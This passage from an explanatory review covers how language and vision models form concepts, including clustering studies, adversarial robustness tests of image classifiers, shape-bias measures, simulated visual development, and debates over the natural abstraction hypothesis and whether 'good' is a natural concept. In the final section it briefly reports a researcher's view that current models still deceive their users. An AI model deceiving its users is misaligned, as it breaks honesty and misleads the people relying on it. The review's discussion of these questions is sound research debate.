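The researchers derived each model's categories by sorting its representations of the items with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They compared the clusters with the human categories using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Every model scored above chance, and the average was about 0.45 for the representations at the models' input and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large,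 an early Google language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Even the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of recent models.

The models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. Shani and colleagues tested whether the representations of more typical items were closer to that of their category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. It was weaker still in the layers that separated the categories best. These models put robins and penguins in roughly the right group, but placed robins hardly any closer to "bird" than penguins.

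The comparison may underestimate how much information about typicality the models contain. A network could store typicality in ways other than distance from the category's name, and Xu and colleagues used a language model's representations to predict how people rank animals by speed. The comparison also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so it leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

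The most striking claim in the study is about compression. Shani and colleagues scored each grouping $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D,$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. A lower score is better. The formula has no $Y$, because the researchers had no outside quantity for the categories to predict and used compactness as a substitute for meaning. With $\beta$ set to 1, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer in meaning.

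The scores don't support the word "richer". Suppose a model represents each of four animals by two numbers, with the robin at (3, 1), the bat at (3, 0), the penguin at (0, 1) and the mouse at (0, 0). The first number mostly tracks flight, and the second tracks being a bird.

| Grouping | Cost $I(X;C)$ | Spread $D$ | Score $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat; penguin and mouse | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
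| Robin and penguin; bat and mouse | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Robin and mouse; bat and penguin | 1 | 2.50 | 3.50 |

Each grouping sorts the four animals into two pairs, so all three have the same cost. The first has the best score because this model places flying animals close together. K-means would also produce this grouping, because it searches for clusters with a small $D$. People divided the animals into birds and mammals without regard to the model's numbers, so their grouping is at a disadvantage on this score. A worse score doesn't show that categories are richer, since the arbitrary pairs in the last row have the worst score.

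A fairer test would choose a $Y$, such as what people infer about a new animal from its category, and check whether human categories preserve more information about $Y$ at the same level of compression. The colour research ran a similar test and found that human colour categories were nearly optimal. The inefficiency that Shani and colleagues found may therefore come from leaving $Y$ out of the formula.

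They also found no correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and took this to mean that efficient compression doesn't predict ability. The lack of correlation could equally mean that $\mathcal{L}$ measures little that matters. Their explanation, that human categories support flexible generalisation and causal reasoning, is plausible, but it comes from earlier psychology and not from these measurements. These objections don't affect the findings on category boundaries and typicality, which don't depend on $\mathcal{L}$.

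### Pictures at several resolutions

In vision, coarse-graining might stop a network from learning the wrong details, such as the faint patterns that may have led a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute such failures to a mismatch between how people and networks learn to see. People recognise a cat from a continuous stream of views, at many distances and degrees of blur, while their eyes make constant small movements. A classifier usually learns from single sharp pictures. It may then agree with people about most pictures, but an attacker can search for the exceptions.

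Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore gave their classifier several coarse-grainings of a picture at once. For each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, they made copies 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarged these to the original size and stacked them with the full-resolution version. They also added random noise to every version, shifted it a little and slightly changed its contrast and colour. The classifier combined predictions from several of its layers, because a change that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still responding to a dog.

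When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered pictures so that the network would assign them to another class, the changes tended to look like that class to people too, instead of like noise. The network also seemed hard to fool. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel slightly, here by up to 8 levels out of 255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, comparable to the best existing methods, even though they skipped the usual step of training the network on attacked pictures. They proposed that a model whose errors under attack typically make sense to people will also be robust.

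Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found otherwise. Using the released code, they measured a robust accuracy of 62% with the same standard test. The higher published figure came from larger models trained for longer, which are not public. With stronger tests, robust accuracy fell to 11%. On CIFAR-100, the stronger tests reduced it from 48% to 14%. These figures come from a corrected version of the re-evaluation. The first version accidentally allowed changes ten times too large, an error that Fort discovered.

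Some of the changes that fooled the network still looked meaningful, such as a clearly recognisable one that turned "cat" into "dog", but others did not. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust networks produce interpretable changes, but that producing them doesn't make a network robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced them and turned out to be only slightly robust.

A network can have one of these properties without the other. The alterations look meaningful if the network's idea of a dog roughly matches a person's across large changes to a picture. Robustness requires that no picture within a very small distance of the original gets the wrong label, and a network with broadly the right idea of a dog can still mislabel many such pictures. People who cite this work as evidence that networks and humans converge on the same concepts can still point to the meaningful alterations,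 but not to the robustness. Anyone who needs a concept to hold up under attack should test it against attacks, even if it looks human.

### Shape and texture

Blurring a photograph of a cat removes the fur long before it removes the outline. Networks that learn from sharp photographs can use either, and an influential experiment by Geirhos and colleagues suggested that they rely on texture where people rely on shape. The researchers made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, and recorded which of the two people and networks named. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

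$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People mostly chose the shape, while the networks mostly chose the texture. Shape bias has since become a standard measure of how humanlike a network's vision is, but it has serious faults.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A network can therefore raise its shape bias by getting worse at textures. Many of the pictures used to measure shape bias are also hard to make out. When people named the textures, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When networks could choose from all their classes, they recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues built a clearer set of pictures that shows shape and texture separately. On these,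 people's agreement about textures rose to 0.80, and the networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* shows how the ratio can hide a large difference in accuracy. On pictures that showed only an object's outline filled with a texture, people named the shape correctly 87% of the time and the texture 56% of the time. Five leading networks averaged 35% for shape and 27% for texture. The ratios are close, at 0.61 for people and 0.56 for the networks, even though people recognised more than twice as many shapes. The tasks differed somewhat, because the researchers told people which of the two to name.

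It is unclear whether the early networks relied on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time and measured how accurate the networks remained. They smoothed pictures to suppress texture. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Nine large pieces broke up the overall shape, and 36 small ones also broke up the shapes of parts.

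An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% when the overall shape was broken up, but only 28% when the parts were broken up too. People kept 76% in that last condition. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. An earlier study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, similarly found that networks respond to pieces of an outline but not to how the pieces fit together. Newer training methods help a lot, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy in the condition where the ordinary one kept 28%.

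Networks still seem to have difficulty recognising overall shape. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, writes that researchers led by Biyu J. He of New York University reported in September 2026 that more than 200 networks did worse than people at recognising objects from overall shape alone. A good test should measure this ability directly instead of setting it against texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) does so with pairs of pictures that contain the same local textures, arranged to form different objects. A network has to recognise both pictures, so it can't succeed by identifying the textures alone.

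### A simulated visual childhood

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their sight takes years to mature. This poor early vision may be an advantage. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha has studied children who were born blind and gained their sight later, so they never went through the early blurred stage. Much of their vision is intact, but they have particular trouble with generalising and with combining information across a large area. They also spent years without any sight, so their difficulties can't be attributed to the missing blur alone. Neural networks allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change only the images a network is trained on early in training.

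The developmental visual diet is a training schedule that does this in detail. Its designers collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted curves for acuity (how fine a detail people can see) and sensitivity to colour and contrast. They then processed the training pictures to match a simulated age that increased during training. In one of the main versions, each pass through the pictures stood for two months of life.

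To imitate poor acuity, they blurred the pictures. To imitate weak colour vision, they mixed each picture with a grey copy. If $S_t$ is colour sensitivity at age $t$, running from 0 to 1, the mixture is

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\, I_{\text{colour}}.$$

At a sensitivity of 0.2, a pixel with a red value of 200 and a grey value of 100 would get a red value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120.

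Contrast took more work. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where coarse waves carry the broad layout and fine waves carry the detail. The designers deleted every wave whose power was below a threshold,

$$T_t = \frac{k\, P_{\max}\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity from 0 to 1, $t$ is the age in months, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The threshold falls with age, so fainter patterns gradually appear.

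Blur and low contrast sensitivity remove different parts of a picture. Suppose a picture has four components and the contrast threshold is 5, with all strengths invented for illustration. Blur removes the fine components, while low contrast sensitivity removes any component weaker than 5, whether fine or coarse.

| Component | Scale | Strength | After blurring | After the contrast threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
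| Body outline | Coarse | 100 | Kept | Kept |
| Sharp edge of an ear | Fine | 20 | Removed | Kept |
| Faint shading | Coarse | 2 | Kept | Removed |
| Fur | Fine | 1 | Removed | Removed |

The contrast threshold keeps the components that define the animal's shape and removes the rest. Blurring removes the fur too, but it also loses a useful edge and keeps the shading.

Networks trained on this schedule reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network, but were somewhat less accurate on normal pictures. The designers also trained networks in which only one of the three abilities developed. Contrast sensitivity contributed most, both to shape bias and to handling distorted pictures. This was unexpected because earlier researchers had mostly credited blur. The designers' explanation, given in the table, is that weak patterns carry little beyond texture, while strong coarse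 ones carry the overall structure.

The order of the developmental stages also mattered, since the networks' preference for shape was weaker when the designers shuffled them. Seeing the degraded pictures first therefore adds to the benefit of learning from them.

The designers' other tests make it unlikely that the developmental networks' shape-bias score rose to 0.90 only because they became bad at textures, which the score's faults would allow. The networks were better than large vision-language models at recognising abstract shapes hidden in scenes, such as an outline formed by the layout of a landscape. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures, a common way to raise shape bias, scored well on shape bias but poorly on hidden shapes. The developmental networks were also about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on pictures heavily distorted by noise, blur or bad weather.

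They also resisted deliberate attacks better, with accuracy under one standard attack rising from 11% to 39%. Given what happened to the multi-resolution classifier, that figure deserves some caution until other researchers have tried hard to break these networks.

Using shape as people do is only part of having their concepts. A robin's outline is quite different from a penguin's and closer to that of a bat in flight, so a network that relied on shape alone could easily group the robin with the bat rather than the penguin.

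### Related experiments and a rival explanation

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, using networks that learn without labels. Their training schedule went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, but had no stage for contrast. They also trained the networks to represent neighbouring frames of a video similarly, since a baby sees objects turn and move smoothly.

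They too found that order matters. They scored networks by their errors on distorted pictures, so lower is better. A network trained with the colour schedule scored 84.8 when the schedule ran in its natural order, 87.3 when it was shuffled and 94.1 when it was reversed. A network trained on full colour throughout scored 90.8.

The effect on shape was much smaller than with the developmental visual diet. In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of network on video from a camera worn by a young child, using the staged schedule first and then ordinary training. They measured the percentage of answers that followed shape when a picture's shape and texture conflicted.

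| Network | Staged schedule | Shuffled schedule | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR with a transformer | 29.1 | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| SimCLR with a ResNet | 45.1 | 34.2 | 41.1 |
| DINO with a transformer | 19.2 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO with a ResNet | 24.0 | 21.7 | 19.3 |

SimCLR and DINO are methods of learning from pictures without labels. The staged schedule beat ordinary training by 0.1 to 9.3 percentage points on a test with only three classes of object. On plain silhouettes, the ResNet trained with SimCLR scored 41% after the staged schedule, compared with 54% after ordinary training. Cai and colleagues describe the resulting shape bias as human-like, which seems to overstate the result. The missing contrast stage may explain the modest gains, since contrast accounted for most of the effect in the developmental visual diet. But the networks, training data and learning method also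 differed, so this isn't a direct attempt to replicate that result.

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* reports tests of 146 children and nine adults on distorted pictures, and finds that the ability to cope with distortion is essentially in place by age five. The developmental visual diet, however, continues to age 25 because contrast sensitivity matures slowly, and its designers suggest that this slow development may be why contrast matters so much. If children already cope almost as well as adults at five, the later years of the schedule probably explain little about human robustness, even if they help a network.

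A preference for shape may not require poor early vision. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on what a moving agent would see. The networks relied on colour at first and later on shape. The researchers varied the training views and traced the change to seeing many views of the same object, as anyone who moves around does. A side view and a front view share few exact details, so a network that has to treat them as the same object can't rely on those details.

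The two explanations may be compatible. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, learning from neighbouring views reduced errors on distorted pictures about as much as the staged schedules did. The error scores were 86.2 for neighbouring views, 84.8 for the colour schedule and 86.9 for the blur schedule. A network trained with all three had an error score of 72.0.

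## The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world largely determines which details are worth keeping. Training choices, such as simulating a childhood or showing a network many views of the same object, can change which details the network learns to ignore, but under this hypothesis they matter less than they seem to. If it is true, capable machines should learn concepts such as "tree" and "gear" even if nobody tries to make them see or think like people.

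### Three premises

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into one claim about the world, one about learners and one about people.

According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have a compact summary of everything about them that matters far away. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Chaos is one reason to expect such summaries. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until nobody could predict where each ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so these are all that a distant observer could know or use. Wentworth also argues from the success of science. Billions of things could conceivably affect how fast a sled goes down a hill, yet an experimenter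 who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

The hypothesis claims that many different kinds of learners will find the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not each of its hairs, because the hairs' effects never reach the mouse in a form it could predict. Most other creatures near the cat would also need to track its position and direction, whatever they wanted.

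The claim about people is that most of their everyday concepts are among these summaries. It could be false even if the other two claims were true, because machines might all agree on summaries that people had mostly never thought of.

Wentworth planned to test the hypothesis by simulating a system in detail, computing what information survives at a distance and checking whether people recognise it. The next step would be to train different learners on the same simulation and see which summaries they learned. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could list the abstractions in any environment. Chan and colleagues noted almost two years later that no major experiments had followed, partly because the computations are intractable without some shortcut. They thought ordinary research on the internal workings of neural networks was already making more progress on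 the question.

### What would follow for AI

If the hypothesis is true, AI systems would be easier to understand, because researchers would know roughly what to look for in an unfamiliar network. Chan and colleagues report that Wentworth thinks the main problem in the field is that researchers find structure in a network but lack a mathematical account of the things in the world that the structure might represent. Chan and colleagues disagree, because researchers can test what a network's internal states mean by working out how it transforms inputs that people already understand.

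It would also make instructions more reliable, because a system told not to harm birds would have much the same concept of a bird as the person giving the instruction. *Convergence of abstractions* applies the same idea to values. If a system's model of the world included an accurate representation of what people value, engineers might only need to build a simpler mechanism that takes that representation as its goal. The page calls this far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

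### When one learner's concept translates into another's

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and work entirely differently inside, a problem that Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a concept in one such model must still have a counterpart in the other.

They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice and Bob agree on how likely every combination of observations is. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that is not observed but that the model uses to explain what is. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. Two conditions matter:

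- **Mediation:** once the value of the latent is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to work out the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, the molecules in two well-separated regions are independent once the temperature is known, so temperature satisfies mediation. Measuring either region gives the temperature very precisely, so it also satisfies redundancy.

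The theorem assumes that both learners' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen, if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is a function of his, anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If Alice's latent is natural, one rule computes it from $X_1$ and another computes it from $X_2$, and the two rules always give the same answer. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so the two answers are independent too. But the answers are always equal, and two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they don't vary. Fixing Bob's latent therefore also fixes Alice's.

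For the other direction, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This trivially satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. If Alice's latent must be recoverable from whatever Bob uses, it must be recoverable from $X_1$ alone. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from $X_2$ alone too, which is the redundancy condition.

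The result also survives small errors. If $H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B)$ is the uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits, that remains once Bob's is known, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the observations are from being independent given Bob's latent, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the observations.

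### A lamp and a coin

Suppose two cameras film a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. Each camera records the lamp perfectly, and also records whether a speck of dust has landed on its own lens. The state of the lamp is a natural latent because either recording shows it and, given that state, the recordings are independent, since dust on one lens is unrelated to dust on the other. An observer might use a more elaborate latent, such as the lamp together with the first camera's dust, but can't leave the lamp out, because then the recordings would share something the latent didn't explain.

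If Alice used the more elaborate latent, her guarantee would fail, because the second camera provides no information about dust on the first. If Bob tracked only the lamp, he would explain the recordings as well as Alice does but could not recover the rest of her latent.

Now suppose each camera wrongly reports the lamp 1% of the time, and ignore the dust. The recordings are still independent given the lamp's true state, but one recording no longer settles that state. The remaining uncertainty is

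$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 1 bit before anyone looked. By the theorem, any latent that Bob could use to explain the recordings fully leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. If each camera took three independent readings instead of one, the uncertainty left by a camera would fall from 0.08 bits to about 0.002. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones, which usually makes the guarantee much tighter.

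The third case is a bent coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice and Bob see only two flips. The coin's bias satisfies mediation, because the flips are independent once the bias is known, but it fails redundancy badly. After one head, there is still a 25% chance that the coin favours tails, so 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains even about which side it favours.

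Bob therefore doesn't need the concept of bias. He could use the rule that the first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails and the second matches it two times out of three. This gives exactly the same predictions as Alice's model, and nobody could recover the bias from it.

With more flips, the bias becomes close to natural. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips. After seeing the second batch, an observer has on average only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. A concept's guarantee thus comes from repetition in the evidence. Temperature is so close to natural because even a small region of gas contains an enormous number of molecules.

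Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations share some quantity that each determines perfectly and are otherwise unrelated. The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents where they exist, though Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners often will. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, which suits a system that must not depend on any single input.

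### Whether physics fixes the summaries

The claim about the world is hard to dispute for gears. It is less clear that the summaries are properties of the world rather than of the description someone has chosen.

Chan and colleagues object that every definition of a natural abstraction so far depends on how the system is divided into variables. They illustrate this with two particles on a line. Suppose the particles' positions are equally likely to be (4, 6), (6, 4), (−4, −6) or (−6, −4). Each particle's position fixes the other's, so the two share a lot of information. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint (5 or −5) and the second position minus the first (2 or −2). All four combinations of these values are equally likely, so the midpoint reveals nothing about the difference. Physicists regularly use both descriptions, but the variables share information only in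 the first.

Defenders of the hypothesis sometimes reply that their mathematics doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, because it uses information, not distance. That is true of changes within one observation. If one camera stored its recording as a negative, it would still show whether the lamp was on. But the particle example mixes the two observations, which the reply doesn't cover. A better answer is that learners don't choose their divisions freely. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separated in space or time, and any creature with a location in the world has reason to treat here and there, or now and later, as separate. This seems plausible for solid objects but much less so for markets or friendships, where the separate parts aren't obvious.

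Scale causes a similar difficulty. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Several of Wentworth's earlier theorems concern information that survives over an infinite distance, and by that standard the gear's speed is a detail lost to noise. Chan and colleagues point out that most interesting abstractions hold only over a limited range, and that the theory leaves open whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction or a continuum.

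Even thermodynamics involves choices. To calculate a gas's entropy by counting its possible states, physicists have to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and the motion of the molecules doesn't determine the size of those cells. The word "temperature" also covers different things, since it can be defined as the molecules' average energy of motion in a thin gas but not in a box of light. Neither point shows that temperature is arbitrary. Changing the cells doesn't change which way heat flows, and a natural latent only has to relate the parts of one system in the right way, whatever those parts are made of. But the choice of question still matters, because someone who wants to know whether a gas will conduct electricity needs to know more than its temperature.

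The theorems also don't show that the summaries are small. Wentworth once wrote that this was basically proven, but Chan and colleagues replied that the proofs didn't cover the size of the summaries. They agree that our universe has compact summaries at large distances, but they base this on the examples rather than the theorems.

### Different senses, limits and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) disputes the claim about learners. It argues that two systems share an abstraction mainly because they are alike. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue.

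The essay illustrates the same point about computing limits and goals with a simple game. A program moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white squares and can flip the colour of the square it is on. It scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for every square and never group them. A program that has to be short would probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring changed to reward a white outer rim and a black centre, a short program would instead group the squares into "rim" and "centre", even though the grid and the program's view of it had not changed.

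A reply in the comments concedes some of this. Weaker or more specialised learners will use different parts of the set of natural abstractions, though those with similar senses or goals will tend to use similar parts. But as learners become more capable and their goals more general, they need nearly the whole set. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, for example, but both became useful concepts once science had advanced far enough. A system could avoid abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. On this account, any reasoning that is correct and takes little computation has to use natural abstractions.

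Another commenter imagines the two programs playing on one board. Each has to predict the other's moves, so the program whose goal concerns halves now has a use for "rim" and "centre", since those concepts have become part of its environment.

These replies weaken the examples, but they also make the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender could explain any failure to converge by saying that the learner was too weak or too specialised. The commenter who conceded the point about weaker learners said it would count against the hypothesis if general, capable systems failed to converge because they had different goals or were under different pressures. The commenter also predicted that learners choose from a fixed list of abstractions rather than a continuous range. A learner might track a gear's speed or its temperature, but not 0.7 times one plus 0.3 times the other. Chan and colleagues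 note that the mathematics doesn't yet establish this, and that as of 2023 no theorem implied that different learners converge at all.

### How much people contribute to the overlap

When a network trained on human text and photographs learns the concept "chair", the cause could be the structure of the world or the habits of the people who made the data. Similarity between separately trained networks doesn't settle which if they all learned from human-made data.

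AlphaZero is better evidence, because it learned something close to several human chess concepts without training on human games. Chan and colleagues list it in support of the hypothesis. But chess is a small environment with rules that people invented, and AlphaZero had the same goal as a human player. This one case shows that a shared environment and goal can be enough to produce similar concepts, but it doesn't show what happens when either differs.

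Wentworth and Lorell point instead to how children learn words. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out every other possible meaning, so the baby must have identified most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. This is a good argument that people share many concepts before language, but a weaker argument that machines would share them, because babies have much the same brains, bodies and senses as the adults who teach them.

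Some human concepts are conventions rather than natural abstractions. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, since other cultures have measured in cubits. Chan and colleagues think cars, though human-made, are probably as natural an abstraction as trees, because anyone who lived among cars would benefit from the concept.

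Starting from human concepts and looking for mathematics that fits them also risks circularity. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* contrasts this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and arrived at its abstractions by trying to explain it. Wentworth's proposed thermometer would avoid the problem if it worked, because it would compute the abstractions before comparing them with human ones.

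### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the parts of the world about which Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They may disagree about everything else, so a person and a much more capable AI could still meet the condition for, say, the movements of cars. But the condition fails where the AI can predict something that people can't, which is where they would most like a translation.

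Bob's latent must also explain everything the two observations have in common, which people's concepts often don't do. "Bird" captures much of what a robin and a wren share, but not that both live in the same garden. A person's whole model of the two animals might satisfy mediation. It would then contain enough information to recover a natural latent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person has a separate concept for that latent.

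Chan and colleagues raised a further problem that the 2025 theorem doesn't solve. Information theory treats a message and its encrypted version as equivalent if one determines the other, even if decryption would take longer than the age of the universe. One learner's concept could therefore be a function of another's that nobody could compute in practice. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say that the learners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. But engineers who want to read or instruct an AI need a translation that is easy to find.

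Other researchers have tried different starting points. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* and *Factored space models*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. The latter concerns cause and effect between levels of abstraction. Condensation treats concepts as a filing system. A good system stores information in separate pieces, so that answering a question about one part of the world requires consulting as little as possible. Like Wentworth and Lorell, Eisenstat looks for conditions under which two good systems must contain nearly the same pieces. The emphasis on looking things up fits the way people ordinarily use concepts, since they rarely need everything they know at once.

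### Convergent abstractions

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Jan Kulveit (2026) accepts that learners often converge but gives a different explanation. The paper compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike, although their ancestors were very different, because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid swim in the same water but have no backbone, and they evolved a different shape. The resemblance therefore also depends on the backbone that the similar animals happened to share.

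Kulveit expects learners to converge on similar abstractions when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have a limited range of solutions. Some pressures apply almost everywhere. For example, computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from compression. An exact description of an apple would need about $10^{25}$ numbers, while treating it as one object with a position and a momentum takes only a few. Kulveit therefore expects even aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and rough notions of objects and causes. Aliens of about our size living in similar surroundings should also have concepts like "container" and "tool". Only those who studied the Earth or learned from human data should have "chair", "money" and "promise".

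The two hypotheses differ most over what happens when someone relies heavily on a shared concept. Two concepts may agree on every ordinary case because they were shaped only by ordinary cases. If a system then searches for the most apple-like image possible, it may find one that fits its own concept very well but that no person would call an apple. Kulveit concludes from the multi-resolution classifier, whose errors often looked meaningful to people, that human-like visual concepts depend partly on a network's design. The classifier's lack of robustness weakens it as an example of a design that makes a network's concepts match people's, but it fits Kulveit's broader warning that concepts which seem to match can diverge when relied on heavily.

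Defenders of natural abstractions doubt that the hypotheses differ much. One commenter on Kulveit's post argues that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal. If convergence required learners to share much more than that, the commenter says, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Another commenter adds that the repeated evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of one phenomenon, since wings would not keep evolving unless the laws of physics made them useful.

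That seems right about wings, but physics also allows flight by balloon and rocket. Universal pressures can rule out most possible concepts and still leave several that work. The disagreement is therefore about how many good solutions remain. To investigate this, researchers could train systems with different designs and goals in the same environment, then search for cases where their concepts disagree. If the concepts still agreed after such a search, that would favour Wentworth's hypothesis more than agreement on ordinary cases, which fits both hypotheses.

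### Whether "good" is a natural abstraction

The dispute matters most for moral concepts. Some people who have worked with Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, believe that it learned a general and perhaps natural abstraction of good in training. Kulveit doesn't know whether they are right, but writes that if they are, giving AI systems more control would be safer than it looks, and retraining them towards narrower aims might even do harm. If the model's concept only overlaps with the human one under present conditions, the two could diverge once a powerful system started to optimise for the model's version.

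David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, has argued for the optimistic view. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. He thinks models become capable most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and correcting their inconsistencies. He accepts that models still deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam. In a conversation published as *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he also says that AI development, including AI self-improvement, now probably leads to an acceptable outcome, though he puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he considers too high. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov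 found this change of mind strange in someone who understands the dangers of AI so well.

Alfour replies that neither people nor language models have discovered a natural abstraction of good. Human morality works fairly well close to everyday experience but fails far from it, and a model's moral answers depend on how the question is phrased. If morality resembled calculus, Alfour would expect whole classes of moral problems to have agreed solutions, as many integrals do, but people still disagree about abortion and eugenics and haven't worked out how best to raise children or run a democracy. Davidad answers that mathematicians could find the area of a circle centuries before they had a general definition of the integral, and predicts that much of the confusion about morality will clear up by 2032.

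The evidence for davidad's position is thin. He says existing tests don't measure the concept well, and that people with over a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours of conversation. He also says that talking to language models restored his confidence in the idea. Alfour objects that long conversations with a model change a person's associations and tastes, making them a worse judge of it.

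Even some defenders of the wider hypothesis disagree with davidad here. The commenter who called the pressures on learners nearly universal also guesses that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another commenter suggests that moral ideas reflect life as an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated members. Different human cultures might converge on these ideas, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not.

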